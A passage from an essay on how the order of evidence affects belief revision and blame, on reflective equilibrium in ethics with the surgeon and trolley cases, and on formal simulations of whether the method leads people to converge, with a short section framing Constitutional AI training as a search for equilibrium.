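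Giving recent facts more weight is sensible when the thing being judged keeps changing. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil is honest now should pay more attention to last week than to last year. But Tom's act is over, and a fact about it doesn't become more important because Ana heard it last.

A rule can ignore order and still be a bad one. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a "stubborn" rule under which a person never changes their mind, so the order of the evidence makes no difference. Less obviously, averaging can leave a person less confident after two witnesses than they should be after one. If Ana starts out 50% confident that Tom meant harm, and each of two independent witnesses would by themselves raise that to 80%, multiplying the odds makes her 94% confident after hearing both. Averaging 50, 80 and 80 gives only 70%.

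### Giving the latest information priority

Belief revision theory, which developed in philosophy and computer science, usually leaves out probabilities and treats a person as simply believing a statement or not. Its dominant model is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists the *postulates*, or requirements, that revisions should meet in this model. Four of the main ideas are:

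- The person accepts the new information.
- If it contradicts nothing they already believe, they add it and give up nothing.
- Their new beliefs are consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent statements of the same information lead to the same beliefs.

When new information does conflict with old beliefs, the person first withdraws enough of those beliefs to make room for it.

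The first requirement makes order matter whenever two reports conflict. An observer who hears that a mechanic warned the driver, and then hears that he didn't, ends up believing that he didn't, while hearing the reports in the opposite order leads to the opposite belief. Order doesn't matter if each report is compatible with what the person believes after hearing the other. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) notes that accepting two such reports in turn leads to the same beliefs as accepting both at once.

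The AGM postulates place few other constraints on sequences of revisions. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that the postulates don't adequately protect conditional beliefs, such as "if it turns out that nobody warned him, he isn't to blame", and added four more. One of these requires that when a later report contradicts an earlier one, the person ends up with the beliefs they would have had without the earlier report.

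This can discard too much information. In Delgrande and Jin's example, you hear that both Alice and Bob went to a party and later learn that Alice didn't go. The postulate requires you to stop believing that Bob went, even if you have no reason to connect the two. Similarly, an observer who hears that the driver had been warned and had been drinking, and then hears that nobody warned him, would have to stop believing that he had been drinking. Delgrande and Jin solve this by letting people accept a report as a set of separate claims, so that they can keep one claim when another turns out to be false. That seems right if the claims came from different witnesses. But if one witness made both, an error about the warning is some reason to doubt the drinking too.

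Delgrande, Dubois and Lang argue in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging* that there is no reason to give recent information priority if the world isn't changing, and propose combining observations according to their reliability. Schwind and Konieczny go further and define operations that must give the same result whatever order the information arrives in. These proposals suit the driver's case much better than AGM does, because an investigator who hears conflicting reports about the warning should ask which witness was in a better position to know, regardless of who spoke last.

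Giving priority to newer information is easier to justify for laws than for testimony. A later statute normally overrides an earlier one because the legislature has changed the law, but later testimony doesn't change what happened. The AGM theory of belief revision grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in legal codes.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Bayesian conditioning requires Ana to be certain of what she has learned. But she might watch a blurry recording of Tom and come away 80% confident that he was angry, without being able to say what in his face convinced her. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If *x* is her new probability that Tom was angry, then

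P(meant harm) = P(meant harm, if angry) × *x* + P(meant harm, if not angry) × (1 − *x*)

Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that he meant harm if he was angry and a 20% chance if he wasn't. Her new probability that he meant harm is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%.

*Jeffrey conditioning* can depend on order. If Ana's first look at the recording sets *x* to 80% and her second sets it to 90%, she finishes at 90%. In the reverse order, she finishes at 80%. Critics have treated this as a defect.

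Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that reversing the order of the probabilities doesn't reverse the order of the evidence. In an example that Weisberg borrows from Lange, someone in dim light is 10% confident that a jellybean is red. One glance raises this to 80%, and a second raises it to 90%. The *Bayes factor*, which is the new odds divided by the old odds, measures what each glance contributed. The first glance took the odds from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36, and the second took them from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If the person had instead gone from 10% to 90% and then down to 80%, the factors would have been 81 and 4/9. The second glance would then have been evidence *against* red, so these can't be the same two glances. If the original glances had come in the opposite order, the person would have gone from 10% to 20%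 and then to 90%, the same final confidence as before.

Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap told Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new probability reflects all of a person's evidence, including what they had before. In 1978 Hartry Field showed how to separate the new evidence from the old. Wagner later proved that two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order if each update has the same Bayes factor in both orders and, apart from special cases, only if it does.

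The same mathematics applies to learning from other people's opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine that you are 40% confident that candidate X will win an election and then read an equally well-informed columnist who is 80% confident. Splitting the difference gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives 73%. You also give candidate Y a 50% chance, and you think the two candidates will probably both win or both lose. A second columnist gives Y 60%. If you split the difference each time and use Jeffrey's rule to adjust your other opinions, your final confidence in Y will be 59% if you read about X first and 63% if you read about Y first. If you multiply the odds instead, it will be 72% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting a few plausible conditions, only multiplication always avoids the order effect. But multiplication can make you overconfident if you and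 the columnist got your opinions from the same source.

*Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019) argues that Lange's reply saves Jeffrey's rule from one objection only by exposing it to another. The second objection is that if the probabilities that go into the rule can't be swapped without changing the underlying experience, they are the wrong kind of input.

Weisberg raises a different problem, with undercutting defeaters. Suppose the jellybean's appearance raises someone's confidence that it is red from 10% to 90%, and they then notice that the room has red-tinted lights. Their confidence should return to 10%, and it should stay there throughout if they notice the lights first. But Jeffrey's rule gives the same result in either order only if the appearance has the same Bayes factor, 81, in both cases. In that case, someone who already knew about the lights would still become 90%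 confident. Noticing the lights afterward wouldn't lower their confidence either, because the lights had no bearing on the jellybean's colour before the person looked, and the rule keeps the two independent.

Ana can usually avoid this problem by treating the report, not the fact reported, as her evidence. She can accept that a witness said Tom threatened to break the laptop, and estimate how likely honest and dishonest witnesses are to say so. If she learns that the witness is a liar, before or after hearing the report, it loses its force. Weisberg would answer that something could undermine even her belief that she heard the report. That possibility matters for a general theory of knowledge, but seldom when someone is judging a colleague.

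### Three reasons the path can matter

Ana and Ben may investigate the same act, with the same starting opinion and the same facts, and still reach different verdicts. One possible reason is that they learned the facts in different orders and each used a rule that gives too much weight to the last one.

A second possibility is that the order was itself informative. In Weisberg's traffic light example, someone who sees red and then green should draw a different conclusion from someone who sees green and then red, although both have seen the same two colours. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a pundit who gives serious opinions if you consult him first but wild ones if you insult him by calling a rival first. If the driver admitted to the mechanic's warning only later, the delay would also be informative.

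Ana's and Ben's early verdicts might also have led them to ask different questions. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose a *path model* in which people first ask whether someone caused a bad event and then whether that person acted intentionally. If they decide the act was intentional, they consider the person's reasons; otherwise, they consider whether the person should and could have prevented the event.

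Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, tested whether people look for information in this order. In three studies, participants learned about a negative event and could then seek more information, in a limited way in the first study and an open-ended way in the second. In both, participants were most likely, and quickest, to seek information in the order the model predicts. The third study found the same under time pressure, so the pattern doesn't seem to require slow, careful thought.

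Asking in this order is efficient, because there is little point in asking why someone did something by accident. But after an early mistake, people may never learn the facts that would correct it. Suppose Ana hears about Tom's threat, decides that he acted on purpose and asks about his reasons. She learns that he had quarrelled with the laptop's owner, considers this a poor justification and stops asking. She never finds out that the floor was wet. Ben hears about the floor first, decides that the fall was an accident and asks only whether Tom could have avoided slipping. He never hears about the threat or the quarrel. Ana and Ben could disagree even if each combined the evidence they had perfectly, because they stopped with different evidence.

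Guglielmo and Malle's studies support the claim that people seek information in a particular order, but not the claim that this order often leads them to different final verdicts. People may correct themselves when an answer surprises them, or others may ask the question they skipped. For example, if Ana has to justify her accusation in public, someone will probably mention the floor.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would first give everyone the same facts in one of two orders and explain that a coin toss had decided which. The order would then carry no information and participants would have no questions to choose, so any remaining difference in their judgments would probably come from how they weighted the facts. A weighting error should also grow as the facts move further apart, as it did in the 1993 study. If the difference disappeared once people knew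 about the coin toss, they had probably been treating the order as a clue, and the difference should return if the researchers said that Tom's lawyer had chosen the order.

Researchers could test the effect of search by letting participants choose their own questions and recording what each one learned. They could then give each person's facts, all on one page, to somebody new. If the newcomers disagreed about as much as the original participants had, the selection of facts would explain most of the disagreement. Telling the original participants what they had missed would be a less reliable test, because the missing facts would arrive last, and people who give too much weight to the latest information might change their verdicts more than those facts warranted.

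## Reflective equilibrium as the mutual adjustment of principles and cases

Ana could use probability theory to work out whether Tom meant to break the laptop, because her question was about a fact. Probability theory is much less help to someone who knows all the facts but whose verdict on a case conflicts with a moral principle she also believes. She has to change one or the other. Philosophers usually say she should seek *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which her principles and her judgments about cases fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. The term also refers to the method of reaching that state.

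Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that people already have many moral convictions when they begin to think about ethics, and the method starts from those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, though more philosophers use it than say so. Thomson was using it when she challenged Foot's principle with the Switch case.

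### From Goodman to Daniels

Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies the rules of logical inference. Take the rule that whatever has held in every observed case will hold in the next one. It fits our expectation that the next piece of copper will conduct electricity because all the others have. But if every man we have met at a party is a third son, we don't expect the next one to be, so we amend the rule. At other times we keep the rule and give up the inference, as when a gambler who accepts the rules of probability stops expecting red after a run of black. Goodman thought that rules and inferences justify each other through such adjustments. He admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous.

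John Rawls brought the idea into ethics. He introduced the name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but Cath (2016) notes in *Reflective Equilibrium* that Rawls had already been advocating essentially the same method. In a 1951 paper, Rawls counted only judgments that people had not reached by consciously applying a principle. If someone condemns a lie only because she has a rule against lying, for example, her verdict is no evidence for the rule. Rawls later dropped this requirement, according to a course handout titled *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007). By 1974 he held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular cases to first principles.

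A *considered judgment* is one that a person makes confidently and in conditions that favour good judgment. She should be well informed and calm, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. A hospital manager whose bonus depends on the number of transplants is badly placed to judge a surgeon who kills for organs. Even considered judgments are only "provisional fixed points", in Rawls's phrase, and a person may later reject any of them.

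A person reaches a *narrow* reflective equilibrium when she finds the principles that best fit her initial judgments, after a few minor adjustments. This clarifies what she thinks but doesn't tell her whether she should continue to think it. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, personal identity and how societies work. Rawls thought wide equilibrium was the kind that mattered in moral philosophy, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it.

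Norman Daniels developed the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium in 1979. He described wide equilibrium as a fit among a person's considered judgments, principles and background theories. He also required the background theories to have some support apart from the judgments that the principles were meant to fit. Otherwise a person could invent a theory to match her judgments, cite it in support of her principle, and be no better justified than in narrow equilibrium.

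### The surgeon and the five patients

Suppose Ruth believes that one should always do what saves the most lives. The principle fits many of her judgments. She thinks a lifeboat should go to five swimmers before it goes to one, and that a doctor with five doses of a drug should treat five people who need one dose each, not one person who needs all five. Then somebody asks her about a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting his organs. She is sure that the surgeon must not do it. She now has three beliefs that can't all be true:

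1. One should always do what saves the most lives.
2. Killing the patient would save the most lives.
3. The surgeon should not kill the patient.

Ruth should examine the second belief first, because the conflict may be only apparent. If surgeons killed patients for their organs, people would avoid hospitals, and more might die. That is a good reason to condemn the practice in any real hospital, and it lets her keep both the principle and the verdict. But she can imagine a case in which nobody ever finds out. If she still thinks the killing is wrong, its effect on public trust was not her main reason, and she has to change her mind about something else.

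She could drop the principle, arguing that she is more certain about the surgeon than about any general claim, and that a single exception makes a principle containing the word "always" false. But she would then have no explanation for her judgments about the lifeboat and the drug. Someone who shares Dancy's doubts about moral principles may not mind, and could try to make her judgments about cases fit one another without any principle. Rawls and Daniels both took equilibrium to include principles, but it isn't clear why principles should be the only thing nobody may give up.

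Ruth could instead restrict the principle, so that one should save the most lives *unless this requires killing someone*. This preserves her judgments about the lifeboat, the drug and the surgeon, but it also forbids turning the trolley in Switch, which she thinks is permissible. She could then narrow the exception to killing someone *as a means*. This version permits Switch and forbids Push and the transplant. But it also forbids killing one person as a means of saving a million, so she may need another clause.

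A critic will suspect Ruth of just restating her verdicts as a rule. Daniels's requirement of independent support helps answer this suspicion. Suppose Ruth adopts the theory that people have authority over their own bodies. If her only reason for it is that surgeons would otherwise be allowed to kill for organs, the theory adds nothing. But she may also need it to explain why doctors must ask before they operate, and why nobody may take a kidney from an unwilling donor who would survive without it. Those judgments have nothing to do with killing one person to save five, so they give the restriction on killing some independent support.

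Her last option is to give up the verdict and accept that the surgeon should kill the patient. Five people will die if he doesn't, and each of them has as much to lose as the patient. The original principle is also simpler than any restricted version. And her reaction may come from a source she wouldn't trust, such as horror at cutting a man open. She can check this by imagining that the surgeon could kill the patient painlessly in his sleep by pressing a button. If she is still as sure that it would be wrong, horror at the surgery doesn't explain her verdict. Nearly everyone shares her verdict, which is some evidence for it unless they all share the same bias.

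Philosophers sometimes give up a verdict they have long defended. In 2008 Thomson argued that the bystander in Switch must not turn the trolley, the opposite of what she had held in 1985. She had come to think that someone who wouldn't give up his own life to save the five is not permitted to sacrifice another person for them.

Restricting the principle seems the best of the three choices for Ruth, since it keeps the judgments she is surest of and has some independent support. But that depends on how confident she is in each belief. A committed utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best consequences, could go through the same steps and give up the verdict instead. Whichever she picks, Ruth has to recheck her other judgments, because resolving one conflict can cause another. A separate problem is whether people who start from different judgments, or take the steps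 in a different order, end up in the same place.

### What one counterexample does to a principle

Psychologists have given real people a problem like Ruth's. People are good at dismissing evidence that contradicts their moral views. In a study of attitudes to the death penalty, people who read evidence against their position tended to become more convinced of it. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, suspected that people would find it harder to dismiss a conflict between two of their own beliefs.

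In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online read six short stories and judged what someone did in each. For one group, the last story was about the surgeon. The other group read a story unrelated to morality instead. Everyone then used an unmarked slider, scored from 0 to 100, to rate their agreement that, when lives are at stake, people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people strongly agree with this principle when they haven't just read a case like the surgeon's. About six hours later, 67 participants came back, read some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

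People who had read about the surgeon agreed less with the principle. Among those who came back, the gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations right after the stories and 0.59 six hours later. Psychologists usually consider both gaps medium to large. The surgeon group's ratings did not reliably change between the two measurements.

A second experiment began with 373 people, 117 of whom remained in the final analysis. It repeated the first and added two groups that rated the principle only after the delay. The results below give the chance that a random member of the control group agreed with the principle more strongly than a random member of the group that read about the surgeon. A figure of 50% would mean the story made no difference.

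| When participants rated the principle | Chance that the control participant agreed more |
|---|---|
| Right after the stories | 82% |
| Six hours later, having also rated it earlier | 80% |
| Six hours later, for the first time | 67% |

The last row is the most informative. Participants who rated the principle twice might have roughly remembered their first rating and tried to be consistent. Those who rated it only in the evening had no earlier rating to match, and they still agreed with it less than people who had never read about the surgeon.

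These people may have been doing what Ruth did, or the story may only have produced a contrast effect, in which a horrible example temporarily makes the principle look worse. The six-hour delay is good evidence against a passing mood, but participants may still have remembered the surgeon when they reread the principle. Horne and colleagues think this unlikely, because people solving a problem seldom recall an earlier one with the same structure unless something reminds them of it. But a sentence about doing whatever it takes to save lives could well remind someone of a surgeon who kills for organs. If it did, they had a relevant counterexample in mind, which is a good reason to agree less with the principle.

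A bigger worry is that one group had just read about a killing and the other had just read something with no moral content, so any grim story might have produced part of the effect. A better control would be a story about an equally gruesome killing that saves nobody, which should upset people as much without counting against the principle. About two-thirds of the participants also failed to return. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the early ratings of those who left and those who stayed, but the differences in the second experiment were fairly close to reliable.

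It is also unclear whether participants' moral beliefs changed. Some may have agreed with "whatever means necessary" because they pictured a difficult rescue, and then realised that the phrase covers murder. They would have learned what the sentence implied, perhaps without changing a moral belief. Horne and colleagues think most participants had killing in mind, but acknowledge that some may have understood the principle in this weaker way.

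Even on the favourable reading, the experiments captured only the first step of the method. A lower rating on a slider could mean that someone dropped the principle, restricted it, or became less sure of it. Researchers could find out which by asking participants to rewrite the principle until they were happy with it. They could also give some people a strong argument for the principle before they read about the surgeon, and see whether any of them give up their verdict on the case instead. If people only ever revised the principle, they would be fitting principles to their reactions, not adjusting each to the other. The order in which philosophers saw the cases sometimes influenced which principles they endorsed, so readily revising a principle to fit the latest example isn't necessarily a sign of careful thought.

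### Coherence among prejudices

Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs fit together is no evidence that they are true. He saw no reason to treat a person's confidence in her starting judgments as a sign that they are credible, and he feared that the method amounts to a "re-shuffling" of prejudices. A slave owner could bring his judgments about slaves into line with a principle about natural superiority and have a coherent view.

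Peter Singer suggested where some of the bad judgments come from. Our ancestors could kill each other at close quarters long before anyone could kill by throwing a switch, so we may have evolved a strong aversion to the first kind of killing but not the second. That would explain why people condemn Push and accept Switch. But Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

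Defenders reply that this is an objection to narrow equilibrium. In wide equilibrium, the slave owner must also consider the evidence from biology and history about natural superiority, and he won't be able to keep his view once he does. Ruth can treat Singer's theory as one of her background theories and discount any judgment that it explains away. Singer's argument also depends on a moral judgment, that the manner of killing doesn't matter, and he needs a source for that judgment. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, observe that Singer calls some basic moral principles "rational intuitions".

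This reply only partly succeeds. The slave owner's errors were largely factual, so facts can correct them. But someone who knows all the biology and doesn't care about other people's suffering has made no factual mistake.

The better answer to Brandt is to concede that coherence alone gives beliefs no credibility. Goodman himself thought that coherence can increase the credibility beliefs already have but can't create it. Suppose that ten independent judgments all support a principle, and that each is one and a half times as likely if the principle is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds in its favour by about 58. If each judgment is equally likely either way, the odds stay the same however many judgments there are. The judgments also have to be independent, and Ruth's are not entirely, since she got many of them from the same parents and teachers.

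So the method works only if some of our initial moral judgments are at least slightly reliable. Beisbart and Brun accept this. They think that people are reasonably good at telling which of their beliefs are credible, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume this. That is true, but it gives no reason to change her mind to a sceptic who trusts her eyes and her arithmetic but doubts moral judgments.

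### The person who approves of random killing

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a related objection in 2010. A man could be calm, well informed and have nothing to gain, yet be completely confident that we ought to kill people at random. By Rawls's standards, this would be a considered judgment. If he adjusts his other beliefs to fit it and makes no mistakes, he will be in reflective equilibrium, but his view will still be unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath conclude that following the method perfectly isn't enough. A person also needs reasonable starting judgments, and something other than the method has to make them reasonable.

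Carl Knight doubts that admitting only judgments that are already justified would solve this problem, because people can often produce little evidence even for the moral judgments they hold most firmly. Sorting the judgments in advance would also require standards of justification, which are among the things we hoped to assess. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue against selecting judgments beforehand at all. Filters can remove the wrong ones. For example, a man with far-right views might have a faint sense that equality matters but no confidence in it. If only confident judgments count, he has to set aside the one that might have led him to better views.

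T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, said that we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting his conclusions as justified. We should find where his reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better choice at that point. This seems the right way to treat the advocate of random killing, but it concedes Kelly and McGrath's main point, since reaching equilibrium then doesn't guarantee justification.

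Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, regards moral inquiry as more like politics, in which people who have to live together look for rules they can all accept on reflection. Their starting judgments don't need to match an independent reality, because the rules are for the people who hold those judgments. Lenman therefore rejects Kelly and McGrath's assumption that moral inquiry is an attempt to discover truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. That assumption is why they need some assurance that our starting judgments reflect those truths.

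But then much depends on who takes part. A group of contented bigots could reflect together and settle on rules that suit them all. Lenman wants the rules to be acceptable to everyone who must live under them, and he admits that this is already a moral commitment. Most people will share it, but the bigots don't, and he can't claim to have derived it from a neutral method. The problem of unreasonable starting points therefore largely remains, now as a problem about people who reject this commitment.

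### Whether the method is too vague to follow

If the method can accommodate every criticism, it may have no content of its own. Ruth may use any argument, theory or judgment, and may revise any of them, so it is hard to say what would break the rules. Joseph Raz concluded that it is just ordinary philosophical argument, not a distinct method. Tristram McPherson, in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), argues that the method neither explains how moral knowledge is possible nor gives philosophers an informative way to settle disputes about method.

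Scanlon thought the charge of emptiness largely correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the method does rule some things out. Ruth cannot declare a principle or a kind of judgment certain in advance and exempt it from revision. She also cannot exclude a class of considered judgments from the start, as a philosopher would by refusing to consider any judgments about particular cases. Beisbart and Brun add that a general theory of justification shouldn't be expected to determine which intuitions deserve trust. That question belongs to psychology and to theories of particular sources of belief, and people can use the answers as background theories.

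They also think that philosophers should describe the method in more detail. Ruth should want her principles to be simple, precise, wide in scope and easy to apply, as well as consistent with her judgments, and these aims give her reasons to revise judgments that were already consistent. She also needs some limit on revision, because otherwise she could choose any theory she liked and change all her judgments to match. Beisbart and Brun suggest that she may revise as much as she wants as long as she doesn't change the subject. She would be changing the subject if, for instance, she adopted a view on which promises have no force at all, since that is hardly a theory of promises.

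Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, shows that reflective equilibrium can be specific enough to support criticism of a particular argument. She reconstructed Thomson's 2008 argument about Switch as a series of explicit adjustments and compared the result with stated criteria. She found that Thomson could defend one of her changes of mind, but that Thomson had not reached a justified equilibrium. Other philosophers have gone further and turned the method into computer models.

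Ruth can learn from all this which combinations of views she can't keep, what she would lose by giving up her principle or her verdict, and which further cases to consider. She still has to decide which of the two to give up, much as a juror told to weigh all the evidence still has to decide whom to believe.

### Training a language model as a search for equilibrium

AI companies try to make language models behave in line with human values, which they call *alignment*. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes seeing this work as a search for wide equilibrium. The main example is Anthropic's technique Constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles (the "constitution"), then trains on feedback that an AI system gives using the same list.

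Brophy compares the text a model first learns from to raw moral opinions, people's ratings of its answers to considered judgments, its learned behaviour to principles, and the constitution to background theories. Repeated rounds of feedback and retraining correspond to mutual adjustment. Testers who deliberately provoke bad behaviour are looking for counterexamples, much like the person who asked Ruth about the surgeon.

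The comparison is loose in places. Brophy also lists constitutional principles among the moral principles, and early drafts of them among the considered judgments. That matters because Daniels wanted the background theories to be a partly independent check on the principles, and a document can't be an independent check on itself.

Brophy acknowledges other differences. In his view a language model has no beliefs or moral commitments to bring into balance, so its designers do any reflecting. They generally want safe behaviour rather than the justified beliefs that a person seeking equilibrium wants. They also supply the constitution as a set of instructions, whereas a background theory needs evidence from its own field. Finally, it is hard to inspect how a model reaches an answer, while Ruth can at least try to state her reasons.

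The most important difference for revision is that the adjustment may go in only one direction. Suppose a constitution told a model to save the most lives, and the model advised the surgeon to kill his patient. If the constitution is fixed, the designers can only train the model to interpret it differently or to stop giving that answer. Ruth could also decide that the principle was wrong. Brophy recommends that people review the constitution itself when conflicts of this kind persist. Designers who did so would be adjusting principles and cases to each other, though the equilibrium they reached would be theirs rather than the model's.

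## Whether different starting points and orders lead to the same equilibrium

Ruth had several ways to resolve the conflict between her principle and her verdict on the surgeon, and a committed utilitarian might have picked a different one. These choices wouldn't matter much if everyone who followed the method carefully ended up with the same views. Rawls asked whether they would, but declined to speculate. Philosophers can now make a little progress on the question, because *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into rules that a computer can follow.

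### The model

The model starts with a topic, which is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. Deductively valid arguments link the sentences, so some imply others. The sentences a person accepts are her *commitments*, C. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences.

Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, which serve as her principles. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

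Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. Let n be the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- **Account** is how well the theory fits the commitments: A = 1 − (D/n)². D is a sum of penalties. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each sentence that the theory implies but she has no view on adds 0.3.
- **Systematicity** favours theories that get a lot out of few principles: S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))². An empty theory scores 0.
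- **Faithfulness** is how far she has kept her initial commitments, C₀: F = 1 − (L/n)², where L is the number she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

Faithfulness is there because initial judgments may have some credibility, and because someone who abandons all of them may have changed the subject. The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = 0.35 × A + 0.55 × S + 0.10 × F

Beisbart and colleagues use these weights in their examples, but any weights that add up to 1 are allowed. The person then goes through the following steps:

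1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
2. Keep that theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.
3. Repeat until neither step changes anything.

When several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The process must end because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

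### Two people who disagree about one case

Ruth's problem fits into a pool of five sentences:

- m: One should always save the most lives.
- k: One must never kill one person to save others.
- s: The bystander may turn the trolley in Switch.
- p: The bystander may push the man in Push.
- t: The surgeon may kill his patient for the organs.

The principle m implies s, p and t, while the principle k implies that all three are false, so m and k can't both be true. Suppose Ruth starts by accepting s, ¬p and ¬t, where ¬ means "not", and Omar starts by accepting s, p and ¬t. They disagree only about Push, and neither has a view on m or k yet.

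Ruth first looks for a theory and tries k, which contradicts her verdict on Switch and so adds 1 to D. It also implies k and ¬m, on which she has no view, and these add 0.3 each. D is therefore 1.6, and A is 1 − (1.6/5)², or 0.898. The theory has one principle, so S is 1, and she hasn't changed any commitments, so F is 1. Her score is 0.35 × 0.898 + 0.55 + 0.10, or 0.964. The principle m contradicts two of her verdicts, so it scores lower. Omar's scores are the same with k and m swapped.

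| Theory | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|
| k (never kill to save others) | 0.964 | 0.905 |
| m (always save the most lives) | 0.905 | 0.964 |

No other theory scores higher for either of them. Ruth could list her three verdicts as three separate principles, which would fit the verdicts much better (A is 0.986), but the loss of systematicity would lower her score to 0.907.

Ruth now adopts k and reconsiders her commitments. She scores 0.986 if she keeps her approval of Switch and otherwise agrees with the theory, and 0.996, the highest score she can get, if she drops that approval and accepts everything k implies. She therefore concludes, as Thomson did in 2008, that the bystander must not turn the trolley. Another round of revision changes nothing. Omar adopts m by the same steps and concludes that the surgeon may kill his patient.

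They began by disagreeing about one verdict and now disagree about all five sentences. Both followed the rules without a mistake.

### Stopping points, optima and full equilibria

The process stops at a *fixed point*, where Ruth can't improve her score by changing only her theory or only her commitments. At a *global optimum*, the combination of theory and commitments scores at least as high as any other, given her initial commitments. A *full equilibrium* is a global optimum in which her commitments are exactly the theory's content. Ruth and Omar have each reached a full equilibrium.

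A fixed point can fall short of an optimum because the person never changes her theory and commitments at the same time. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), who tested the model more widely in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare the combinations of theory and commitments to squares on a chessboard. At each step, the person can see only one row or one column, so she may be on the best square in both while a better one lies elsewhere on the board.

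An optimum can also fall short of a full equilibrium. Suppose the weights were 0.20 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.25 for faithfulness. Ruth would still adopt k, but she would get her best score by continuing to approve of Switch, which contradicts her theory. Keeping her first verdict would add more to her score than fitting her theory would.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points in a seven-sentence example. In 95% of cases it stopped at a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

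### How often simulated people agree

The divergence between Ruth and Omar could be unusual. To find out how common such divergence is, Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences. For each set, he gave two simulated people random initial commitments. He weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. He counted only full equilibria, reasoning that a critic shouldn't blame the method for the results of an unfinished search.

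Just over half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one. The rest led to several, depending on how ties were randomly broken, so the same person with the same initial judgments can reach different equilibria.

Agreement between two people was rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one for both. Those 648 pairs were about 5% of all the pairs in the simulation.

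Agreeing on everything is a demanding standard, so Freivogel also checked whether two people's views were *compatible*, meaning that someone could accept both sets of commitments without contradiction. At the start, 7% of pairs were compatible, and by the end 31% were. Part of this increase may have little to do with people's views converging. A set of commitments that contradicts itself isn't compatible with any other set, and random sets often contradict themselves. Full equilibria never do, so some pairs probably became compatible only because each person had removed the contradictions in their own views. The average sentence-by-sentence similarity between the two sets also rose modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical.

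Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

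He suggests that systematicity produces the agreement, because few simple theories imply a lot. The first row fits this. But cutting the weight of systematicity from 0.35 to 0.20 while faithfulness stayed at 0.10 didn't reduce agreement. Agreement was lowest where faithfulness had the most weight, which is unsurprising, since people who hold on to different starting points tend to keep disagreeing.

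Critics have also charged that the method could justify anything. Freivogel tested this by starting from every possible set of commitments, 2,186 of them, in each of 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting points per set led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different ones. In these simulations, then, the method ruled out most combinations of views, but it didn't rule out any individual view. In all 30 sets, every sentence in the pool and its negation each belonged to at least one full equilibrium.

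### Four versions of the model

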